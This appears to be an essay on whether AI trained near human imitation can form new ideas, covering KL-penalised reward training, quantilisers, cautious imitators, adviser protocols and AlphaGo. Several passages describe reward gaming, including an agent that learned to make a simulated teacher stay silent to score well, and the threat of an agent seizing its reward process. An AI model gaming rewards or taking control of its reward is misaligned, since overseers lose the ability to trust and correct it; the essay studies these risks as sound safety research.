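In a small experiment in 2018, OpenAI tested the training scheme on five simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The researchers showed the model only how to combine the answers to smaller problems, for example by joining two short paths into a longer one, and gave it no correct answers to whole problems. Once the model could solve the smallest problems, its answers helped to produce training examples for slightly larger ones. On all five tasks, it did about as well as a model trained directly on the correct answers.

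In Ought's relay experiments, each programmer spent a few minutes on a problem and then left it, with notes, for the next. The critic who compared three months with six said that this "did not work at all". That verdict is harsh, given that the participants had little practice at working this way, but it is some evidence that large amounts of ordinary thinking are hard to divide.

By 2025, language models could carry out extremely long tasks that were divided into small steps. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Each call to the model handled one move, and the system corrected mistakes by voting among repeated answers. It completed the puzzle without an error. A model that made one uncorrected mistake in every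 thousand moves would have about an $e^{-1049}$ chance of doing this, effectively zero.

So short steps can add up to very long pieces of reliable work, but in both successful experiments people supplied the method. OpenAI's researchers knew how to combine short paths, and Meyerson and colleagues gave their model a strategy for choosing each move. The algebraists of 1841 would have had to discover for themselves which pieces to work on.

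### Letting a search write the notes

People might not have to come up with the new idea themselves. In *imitative generalisation*, a computer search generates explanatory notes, and people judge how plausible the notes are and what they imply about the data. Beth Barnes explains the method in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI.

Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. The aim is to label new photographs, some of which show huskies on grass. An ordinary network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", since this fits the labelled photographs perfectly. A person would find it much more plausible that "husky" refers to the large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. The method uses that judgement to choose between the explanations. It gives a set of notes $z$ the score

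$$S(z)=\log_2 P_H(z)+\sum_i\log_2 P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

where $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the notes, and $P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$ is the probability they would give to the correct label $y_i$ for photograph $x_i$ if they accepted the notes. People can't judge every candidate, so engineers train models to imitate both kinds of judgement. The search keeps the notes with the highest score. People then use those notes to label some of the new photographs, and a final model learns to label the rest as they would.

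Suppose people think the note about wolf-like dogs is a thousand times as plausible as the one about white pixels. If both fit the labels equally well, the note about dogs scores about 10 bits higher. But a less plausible note can still score higher if it fits the data well enough. If the note about white pixels made each of 20 labels twice as probable as the note about dogs did, it would gain 20 bits and end up about 10 bits ahead.

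In mathematics, such a search could greatly improve the odds of finding a new formalism. Unlike an imitator, it could propose definitions regardless of how often people write similar ones. People would then only have to find the definitions reasonable and be able to use them. Recognising a good idea is often much easier than having it, although Grassmann's readers failed to recognise his.

The search is a serious difficulty because there are far too many possible texts to try them all, and small changes to the wording give little indication of what to try next. Barnes suggests that a model trained to imitate people proposing hypotheses could guide the search. This would help with dog breeds, but for unfamiliar concepts it would bring back the human habits the search was meant to avoid.

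People may also be unable to understand the notes. Writing down everything a network knows about images would take an extremely long text, and Barnes thinks it is even less clear how to explain protein folding to a person. She suggests that the notes could include a neural network with labels on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then use the network's abilities without following every calculation. But a false label could fit the training photographs just as well as a true one. For example, a part that detects snow might be labelled as detecting huskies. To catch this mistake, someone would have to notice that the network was recognising huskies without using their ears, tails or coats.

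The score is much less useful for a concept that people can't judge. If they give every incomprehensible set of notes a low probability, the search will favour familiar ideas. If they give all of them about the same probability, the search will choose between them by their fit to the data, as in ordinary training, and will no longer protect against a husky detector that really detects snow. Barnes hopes that amplification could help people judge long or difficult notes, which again raises the question of whether short human steps can add up to an understanding that no single worker has.

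In the recorded conversation, Christiano said he had no general answer to the problem of concepts that people don't understand, but he suggested searching for concepts with useful properties. To find a notion of an "elegant" proof, for example, one could look for a measure that distinguishes promising lines of inquiry from poor ones, then check what else people would infer from calling a proof elegant. Stuhlmüller asked what would happen if the workers had needed to learn the concepts of "proof" and "inquiry" this way too. The further the reasoning gets from the ideas they started with, the harder it is to see how they could check it. He added that examples don't help much, because any example has to use concepts we already know well.

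### Advice from a slightly smarter adviser

In his 2025 exchange with Byrnes, Wyeth was defending a plan he had developed with Abram Demski, which gets new abilities from an adviser instead of from more copies. The plan starts with a person, the principal, whose values everyone is willing to accept. Engineers build an AI slightly smarter than the principal and train it to give advice that the principal can safely use. A strict protocol determines what the principal may ask and which answers to act on. Engineers record what the principal does with this help, then train a new AI to imitate the pair. That AI becomes the next principal and gets a slightly smarter adviser.

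Wyeth and Demski use a gamble to explain how advice from an untrustworthy source can be useful. The principal can take a guaranteed $6 or gamble on one of ten puzzles, picked at random, which pays $10 if a particular digit of its solution is 1. The puzzles are hard to solve, but solutions are easy to check. If the adviser supplies solutions to seven puzzles and all seven win, the gamble is worth at least $7, so the principal should take it. If the adviser supplies only five winning solutions, it may be hiding five losing ones, and the gamble may be worth only $5. But if the other five puzzles are too hard for the adviser to have solved, it can't have left them out because they lose. About half of them should then win, which makes the gamble worth about $7.50.

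In the most restrictive version of the protocol, the adviser can only prove or disprove statements that the principal has chosen. It can influence the principal only by failing to produce a proof. This restriction limits its opportunities for manipulation, but also prevents it from suggesting a new formalism. Such an adviser could confirm Cayley's theorem for the algebraists of 1841, but only after they had thought to ask whether an array can satisfy an equation. Wyeth and Demski would gradually allow other kinds of advice as they found ways to show that it was safe, eventually perhaps including advice on how to reason. An adviser with that much freedom could introduce ideas that the principal would never have had, but its influence would also be much harder to control.

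Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25 per cent even if everyone did everything right, though he thought the failure might well happen near the human level, where people could recover. Byrnes, who doubts that imitation can capture how people learn, expected the first distillation to lose more ability than the plan could regain. Wyeth later doubted that the plan was workable. The protocol depends on knowing what the adviser cannot compute, and a language model may have done a great deal of the relevant calculation during training.

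## Rewarding an AI while holding it close to human behaviour

Developers of language models usually get beyond imitation more directly than Christiano or Wyeth proposed. They reward an imitator for good results and penalise it for departing from its original behaviour. Both sides should care how much this penalty forbids, because forbidding a lot may rule out new ideas along with bad behaviour, while forbidding little may remove most of what made imitation look safe.

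### What the penalty forbids

Treat a whole piece of work, such as a proof, as a single action $a$. The base policy $\pi_0$ is the imitator, $r(a)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the price of drifting. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

It is convenient here to measure $D$ with natural logarithms, which give an answer in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Putting both terms under one sum gives

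$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}$$

Now define a new policy by multiplying each base probability by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and dividing by whatever total $Z$ makes the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this derivation for an agent's whole sequence of states. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic correctness check.

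*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. An action that the base policy would never take keeps a probability of zero, however large its reward. Any other action can become almost certain if its reward is large enough compared with $\beta$.

Suppose the imitator makes a certain discovery once in a million attempts. A policy that always makes it diverges from the imitator by $\ln 10^6$, or about 13.8 nats. A policy that makes it half the time diverges by

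$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-6}}\approx 6.2\text{ nats}$$

These are small amounts. Spread over a proof of 10,000 words, 13.8 nats comes to about 0.0014 nats per word.

The best policy depends sharply on $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for departing from human behaviour. If the discovery earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the best policy makes the discovery about 2 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 99.8 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.05$.

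The penalty does have a more lasting effect on *how* the system succeeds. For any two actions,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If two proofs earn the same reward, their relative frequency stays the same as in the imitator. Suppose the imitator would prove a theorem by a familiar calculation a thousand times as often as by a new formalism. Rewarding correct proofs makes both more common, but the calculation remains a thousand times as common as the formalism. The formalism becomes more common relative to the calculation only where it earns more reward, perhaps because the reward favours short proofs or because the old methods cannot prove the theorem.

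Setting $\beta$ to zero removes this preference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then no longer depends on the base model, so the system can lose abilities that the reward does not test. With right-or-wrong rewards, every policy that always answers correctly scores equally well, whether or not a person would have reached the answers that way.

### What a search can find

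The formula describes the best policy, but training still has to find it. Trial and error can reinforce a discovery only after the system has made it at least once. For rare discoveries, this is a far greater obstacle than the penalty:

| Chance per attempt under the imitator | Cost of making the discovery certain | Average attempts before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| One in $10^6$ | 13.8 nats | $10^6$ |
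| One in $10^{12}$ | 27.6 nats | $10^{12}$ |
| One in $10^{20}$ | 46.1 nats | $10^{20}$ |

The penalty in nats grows with the number of zeros, while the length of the search grows with the number itself. The last row matches the earlier chain of 20 moves, each of which a person makes one time in ten. Its penalty is only a little over three times that of the first row, but a search with no sign of progress before the end would never find the chain. Rewarding each correct move would shorten the search enormously without changing the penalty.

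*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) analyses how the base model affects this search. One of its error bounds includes a "coverage" term, which is large when the desired policy relies on outputs that the base model rarely produces. So if reward training yields nothing new, the reason may be that the base model never produced anything new for the reward to reinforce, rather than the penalty.

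### Picking from the best of what a person might do

A quantiliser makes the trade-off between success and safety easier to see. Jessica Taylor, who invented it, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motivation with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action will exploit whatever its designers forgot to include in the score.

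A quantiliser ranks the actions the base policy might take by score. It keeps the top-scoring actions that together have probability $q$ under the base policy, then samples from them in proportion to their probability under that policy. At $q=1$, it imitates the base policy. As $q$ approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action the base policy might take.

The actions it keeps have a total probability of $q$, so it must divide their probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to one. It discards the rest. No action's probability can therefore grow by more than a factor of $1/q$:

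$$Q(a)\le\frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}$$

The same factor limits harm. Suppose each action causes some amount of harm, zero or more, that the score ignores. The quantiliser's expected harm is then at most $1/q$ times the base policy's, or ten times when $q=0.1$, as MIRI notes.

To make the one-in-a-million discovery certain, $q$ has to be one in a million, even if the discovery has the top score. Other actions can then become up to a million times more likely than under the base policy. A disaster that the base policy would cause once in a billion attempts could happen once in a thousand, and one as rare as the discovery could become certain. Accepting a 50% chance of the discovery halves the factor, but the equally rare disaster could still happen half the time.

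This is the worst case, and it occurs only if the disaster scores at least as well as the discovery. Most disasters would score badly, so a quantiliser would discard them. The dangerous ones score well because the score is wrong, for instance because the agent has tampered with it.

Applying the rule repeatedly weakens it further. If an agent quantilises each of 20 moves with $q=0.1$, the probability of the whole sequence can rise by a factor of up to $10^{20}$. That is enough to raise the hardest chain in the table, or any equally rare sequence, to certainty, provided that the score can rank single moves.

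The guarantee requires a limit on how *good* the unscored effects of an action can be (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). Without that limit, the base policy's effects may look harmless on average only because rare, enormous benefits cancel rare, enormous harms, and the quantiliser might lose the benefits but keep the harms. Carey proved that only plain imitation has a guarantee in this case. New scientific ideas may well lack such a limit, since their unforeseen effects can be very large in either direction.

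Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the designer wanted a hopping robot to travel forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so the agent trained to maximise it leaned over and fell. On all three tasks, quantilisers achieved more of what the designer wanted than agents that maximised the score. They did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, at $q=0.01$, but somewhat worse on the other two.

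### Why a cautious demonstrator may not help

These calculations assume that the base policy would cause each disaster exactly as often as a person would. A real imitator has to estimate these probabilities, and an agent can have a small KL divergence from the imitator but a large one from the person. Suppose a person would never send a certain email, but the imitator and the agent trained from it both give it a probability of one in a thousand. The person's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite because the agent sometimes sends the email.

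In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues proved that this gap can be very large in unfamiliar situations. Their imitator is Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of code. It predicts actions from a record of what trusted humans did over some period. An agent then pursues a utility function $U$, subject to a limit on its total divergence from the imitator over its lifetime.

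Their Theorem 1 concerns an event $E$ that has just happened for the first time. Choose any target $v$ below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve. The proof shows that some policy does better than $v$ while its total divergence from the imitator, from then on, is at most

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d\ \text{ bits}$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something or, for an event, recognises it. The constant $d$ covers a few standard pieces of code. The remaining term arises because the program searches for a good policy and needs a target number at which to stop. This target is $v$ times $\xi$, where $\xi$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. One can adjust $v$ to make the product simple, though this may lower the target slightly.

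The proof constructs a modified version of each program that might describe the humans. The modified version behaves exactly like the original until $E$ happens, and then does whatever maximises $U$. Its code is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. No amount of human data from before $E$ can change their relative weights, because the two make identical predictions until then. When $E$ happens, the modified programs together still have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the predictor's belief. The predictor therefore gives any sequence of utility-maximising actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the maximiser would give it, which limits the divergence to $\Delta$ bits.

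If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, for example, the agent can maximise $U$ for the next million actions while using an average of at most 0.0001 bits per action. The bound doesn't depend on how cautious the humans were, because the predictor has no data on what they do after $E$. Instead of doing nothing until $E$, the agent can imitate people perfectly, which uses none of its budget, and switch when something new happens.

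More training data helps very little. As the data grows, more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new event takes longer to describe. But Proposition 2 states that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The growth is this slow because reaching step $T$ is a new event for every $T$, and some enormous numbers, such as $10^{10^{100}}$, have very short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

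They also considered replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability between two policies, but that would be worse. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise utility, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the base policy, but a predictor that considers many hypotheses gives very few actions zero probability.

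### The teacher who said nothing

The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on a version of the language model Mixtral that was trained only to predict text. In each conversation, an agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

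The agent's base policy was also Mixtral. The researchers first tried penalising divergence at a fixed rate for each token, but the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or never learned one. They then built a policy that could not exceed a limit on total divergence over the conversation, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats. They ran three experiments at 20 nats and four at 10, but discarded one of the four because its agent had learned so much less than the others.

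With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and a conversation of empty lines could fit a great many replies. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could not establish complete silence, but it used nearly all its budget trying, with moderate success.

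GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared the teachers in pairs. It rated plain Mixtral better than the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 85 per cent. It also rated plain Mixtral more complex and unpredictable than either agent.

Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget did not make the agents behave more normally. With a budget of 10 nats, they were silent about as often as before, and with 20 they were silent more often. The divergence per token had fallen, but the longer conversation left more time after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

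Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you", but they did not measure this. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it. They acknowledge that the experiment did not test whether the highest-scoring strategies are generally simple, as the theorem requires.

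### Cheap discoveries and cheap disasters

Theorem 1 gives some reason to think that an AI can stay close to human behaviour and still form new ideas. The first use of a new formalism is an unprecedented event that is often simple to describe, such as the first proof that multiplies elements nobody has defined. An ideal imitator has no record of what people do after such an event, so it has to consider many possibilities. An agent can then explore the formalism as thoroughly as its reward encourages, with only a small, one-time penalty for departing from the imitator.

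The same theorem is a problem for anyone relying on the penalty to keep the agent safe, because it applies to every utility function. An agent rewarded for good theorems could use the new situation to prove them or, if it can, to take control of the process that issues the reward. Either would incur only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues worry mainly about the second, because taking control might be the only way to keep the reward near its maximum permanently.

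With real models the balance may be worse. The ideal predictor contains every program, including one that invents the formalism, but a real imitator gives a noticeable probability only to things it can already produce. Silence required little departure from the imitator in the experiment because any language model can produce it. A new formalism might have an equally short description as a program and still almost never be written by the model. The limit on departure might therefore have to be much looser to allow a discovery than to allow crude ways of gaming the reward. The Mixtral experiment is consistent with this but is weak evidence for it, since the teacher had nothing to discover.

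A better reward would help somewhat. People can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. But if the reward can reliably distinguish discoveries from disasters, people's safety depends mostly on the reward, and the penalty adds little.

### An imitator that asks

An ordinary Bayesian imitator differs from the human because it averages over its theories about the human. If one theory in a thousand predicts a dangerous action, the average gives that action some probability, and the reward can increase that probability. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that instead uses the most cautious of its plausible theories.

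It keeps a weight for each possible model of the human and updates the weights whenever the human acts. It takes a model seriously if the model's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and with whatever probability is left over, it asks the human to choose:

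$$g(a)=\min_{m}\,m(a),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a g(a)$$

Here $m$ ranges over the models the imitator considers plausible, and $\theta$ is the probability of asking. Suppose a mathematician will either replace a block of coefficients with a single letter or write everything out, and three such models put the probability of using the letter at 10, 12 and 30 per cent. The imitator uses the letter 10 per cent of the time, writes everything out 70 per cent of the time, and asks the remaining 20 per cent of the time.

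If the true model is among the possibilities and starts with weight $w$, the imitator goes on taking it seriously forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The expected sum of the cubes of all the asking probabilities is at most

$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often. A further theorem states that if the human would be extremely unlikely to cause some event, the imitator is unlikely to cause it too.

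The designers illustrated this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent's taste, with $\alpha=10^{-14}$. Roughly 12,300 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation, and the imitator queried the agent about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

The guarantees are much weaker than this performance. If all the models in the example start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about $2\times10^{50}$. The theorem about unlikely events is then useful only for events that the human would cause with a probability below roughly $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. The theorems prove that such an imitator can exist, but they are little help in predicting how well a practical one would work.

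The number of questions it would have to ask is disputed. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the work, one commenter imagined $N$ models of the human facing $N$ dangerous decisions. Each wrong model behaves well until it reaches the one decision it singles out, and only a question can expose it, so the imitator must ask $N$ questions. The number of questions therefore grows like $1/w$, and the commenter thought $w$ might be less than $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a real person. The reply from the paper's side was that real observations would eliminate wrong models in large batches, so the number should usually grow only with the logarithm of $1/w$.

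Another commenter proposed ignoring disagreements too small to matter. If treacherous models have a total weight of at most $\epsilon$ and the true model has at least $\delta$, the imitator can act whenever one choice leads by more than $\epsilon$. It then needs to query a predictable human roughly $\log(1/\epsilon)+\epsilon/\delta$ times. The commenter who had imagined the $N$ decisions accepted this, but saw a significant chance that $\epsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more. The proposer was more optimistic that well-chosen starting weights would keep the ratio small.

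In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues recommend using this imitator as the base policy for reward training. As long as the imitator counts the true model as plausible, it never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. An agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the human, so a budget of 20 nats keeps the agent within 20 nats of the human and rules out any action the human would never take.

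This leaves the agent much less freedom to explore. Suppose a mathematician has just started to use undefined elements. One plausible model predicts that she will multiply two of them, another that she will go back to coordinates, and a third that she will give up. If each model assigns its prediction a probability of one, every action is given a probability of zero by at least one model, so the imitator asks her what to do. Adding a reward doesn't change this, because any action the agent took without asking her would have an infinite divergence from the imitator.

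She then has to make the moves herself, as often and as quickly as she would have made them anyway. The imitator watches her and discards the models whose predictions are wrong, and it may eventually work in the new formalism unaided. Because it keeps learning, Byrnes's objection to frozen weights does not apply. But a thousand fast copies would all have to wait for her at the same point, which is where defenders of imitation hoped speed and numbers would help most.

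Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their proposal has "no roadmap to A+ performance", and they aim for results that are decently superhuman and not catastrophic. They ran no experiments with the asking imitator because nobody knew how to approximate it efficiently. One could train several models and let them vote on what is safe, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might overlook the same thing.

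### Caution about the world, and what curiosity costs

An agent can be equally cautious about how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, described an agent that keeps many models of the world. It selects the most likely models until they cover a fraction $b$ of its belief, say 95 per cent, and chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best. If a human mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan's worst case is zero reward, it lets the mentor act. They proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability that it lets the mentor act falls to zero.

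Their safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has never happened and that a reasonably fast program could recognise. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it probably never causes $E$ before the mentor does. The proof considers a world exactly like the real one until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. No observation made before $E$ can rule this world out, so an agent that takes it seriously avoids $E$ because it might be ruinous. Theorem 1 uses the same device to the opposite effect, with the reward-trained agent exploiting a similar turncoat program.

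If the agent initially gives this altered world weight $w_E$, the chance that it ever causes $E$ first is at most $(1-b)/w_E$. When $w_E$ is one in ten million, keeping this bound below 1 per cent requires $b$ to be within a billionth of 1. A more complicated event normally has a smaller $w_E$, so the agent must be even more pessimistic to get the same guarantee.

This agent can improve on its mentor by making better use of familiar actions. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But the theorem does not distinguish harmful events from harmless ones. The first disaster of some kind and the first proof in a new formalism are both unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves both to the mentor.

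Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents with no such caution. These agents are sure to end up acting optimally from wherever they are, in any world that a computer could simulate. Assuming that the real world offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, they proved that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes something the agent can no longer bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

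This is because such an agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after a thousand attempts. In another possible world, identical so far, the next attempt would have brought maximum reward forever. The agent is required to do well in that world too, so it must try again. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.004 per cent, and it would still have infinitely many to make.

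Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. In a small simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and more curious agents.

The theorem applies to agents that must eventually act optimally in every computable world. Mathematicians do not need to do this, so the theorem does not show that finding new concepts is dangerous. Someone can try out strange definitions on paper and fail repeatedly without harm. An AI could explore in the same way, without a mentor, if it could affect only its own notes and a proof checker. People's safety would then depend on the AI's isolation much more than on its resemblance to humans.

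## What trial and error found that imitation did not, in games and language models

In a board game, a program can try strange moves millions of times without harming anyone, and the rules determine which ones worked. Researchers could therefore use Go and chess early on to compare copying people with learning by trial and error. The main results date from 2015 to 2017, but they are unusually clear.

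### Go with and without human games

Google DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate human play using thousands of expert games, then had it play against versions of itself. Its policy network suggested moves, its value network estimated who was winning, and a search used both to look ahead. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe starting it from random play and having it play 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

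They also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of players on an online Go server. Within 24 hours of training, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one. Tests on professional games gave a more surprising comparison:

| | Trained on human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, 40 days, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice matches the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
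| Error in predicting who won | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The self-taught networks were worse than the human-trained network at predicting professionals' moves, which directly shows that the better imitator can be the weaker player. They were better at predicting which professional would win, but that comparison is slightly unfair because the human-trained network's training gave very little weight to who won.

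Even so, the self-taught networks chose the same moves as professionals about half the time. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the professionals' standard corner sequences, and later favored variations that nobody had known. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

AlphaGo Master, another version, surpassed human players even though it began by imitating them. It then learned by self-play, and in January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, but Master also relied on features that its designers had chosen by hand, so its use of human games may not explain the gap. Both programs far surpassed people when they were trained to win games rather than to match human moves.

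### How a search reached move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth row from the edge, where human tradition strongly discouraged playing at that stage. Commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Move 37*, the policy network gave the move a probability of roughly one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and Lee said the move convinced him that the program was creative.

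The search could find such a move because a low probability only delayed it. Each time the search looked ahead, it followed the move with the highest score. In AlphaGo Zero, whose rule for this was almost identical to that of the first AlphaGo, the score of a move $a$ was

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of looking ahead after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability for that move, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries for all moves, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose the network gives a familiar move a probability of 0.3 and an unusual one 0.0001. If both look equally good, the search tries the familiar move about 3,000 times before trying the unusual one once. If that try goes well, the unusual move's $Q$ rises and the search tries the move again. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a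 blog post, infers that the move must have looked very valuable to overcome such a low starting probability.

Always playing a move that the human-trained network would play one time in ten thousand diverges from that network by only 13.3 bits. A faithful copy of a human expert would presumably also play such a move in about one of every ten thousand such positions, but would have no particular reason to play it in this one. AlphaGo chose it because its value network had learned from self-play which positions tend to win. Move 37 therefore shows what good selection can do with moves that people rarely make, but is much weaker evidence about moves they would never make.

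### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A concept is more than a single surprising move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to other games, which let researchers ask whether a self-taught program had ideas about chess that people lacked.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas in the numbers inside AlphaZero's network. They took positions where its search had chosen one line of play over a worse one. Write $z_t^+$ for the network's activations $t$ moves into the chosen line and $z_t^-$ for those in the worse line. They then looked for a direction $v$ such that

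$$v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\qquad\text{for every } t$$

with as few non-zero entries as possible. Such a direction is a candidate for whatever made AlphaZero prefer the first line.

Two tests removed most of the candidate concepts. In the first, an earlier version of AlphaZero that mostly disagreed with the final version about a concept's positions had to learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second test compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than the human games did.

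Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The percentages of correct answers fit tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 |
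| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from practice, or from easier puzzles in the second test.

One of the concepts illustrates what the players were learning. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the natural square. The advanced pawn left the enemy king slightly exposed, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Grandmasters already know about provoking pawns and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it considers relevant to a position, because it never learned the usual rules of thumb. On Benson-Tilsen's definition, this concept looks more like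 a new combination of known ideas than an idea with no ready translation.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero has probably learned concepts that people don't yet know but could understand. Their study supports this for the concepts they tested. But they had already discarded any concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples, and that step might well have removed concepts too strange for people to learn, along with a great deal of noise. The study does make it plausible that people can learn in a few hours some ideas they had not found in centuries of play.

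### Counting successes over many attempts

Language models are also first trained to imitate human text, and since about 2024 developers have trained many of them further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or makes it use abilities it already had more often.

They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

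$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

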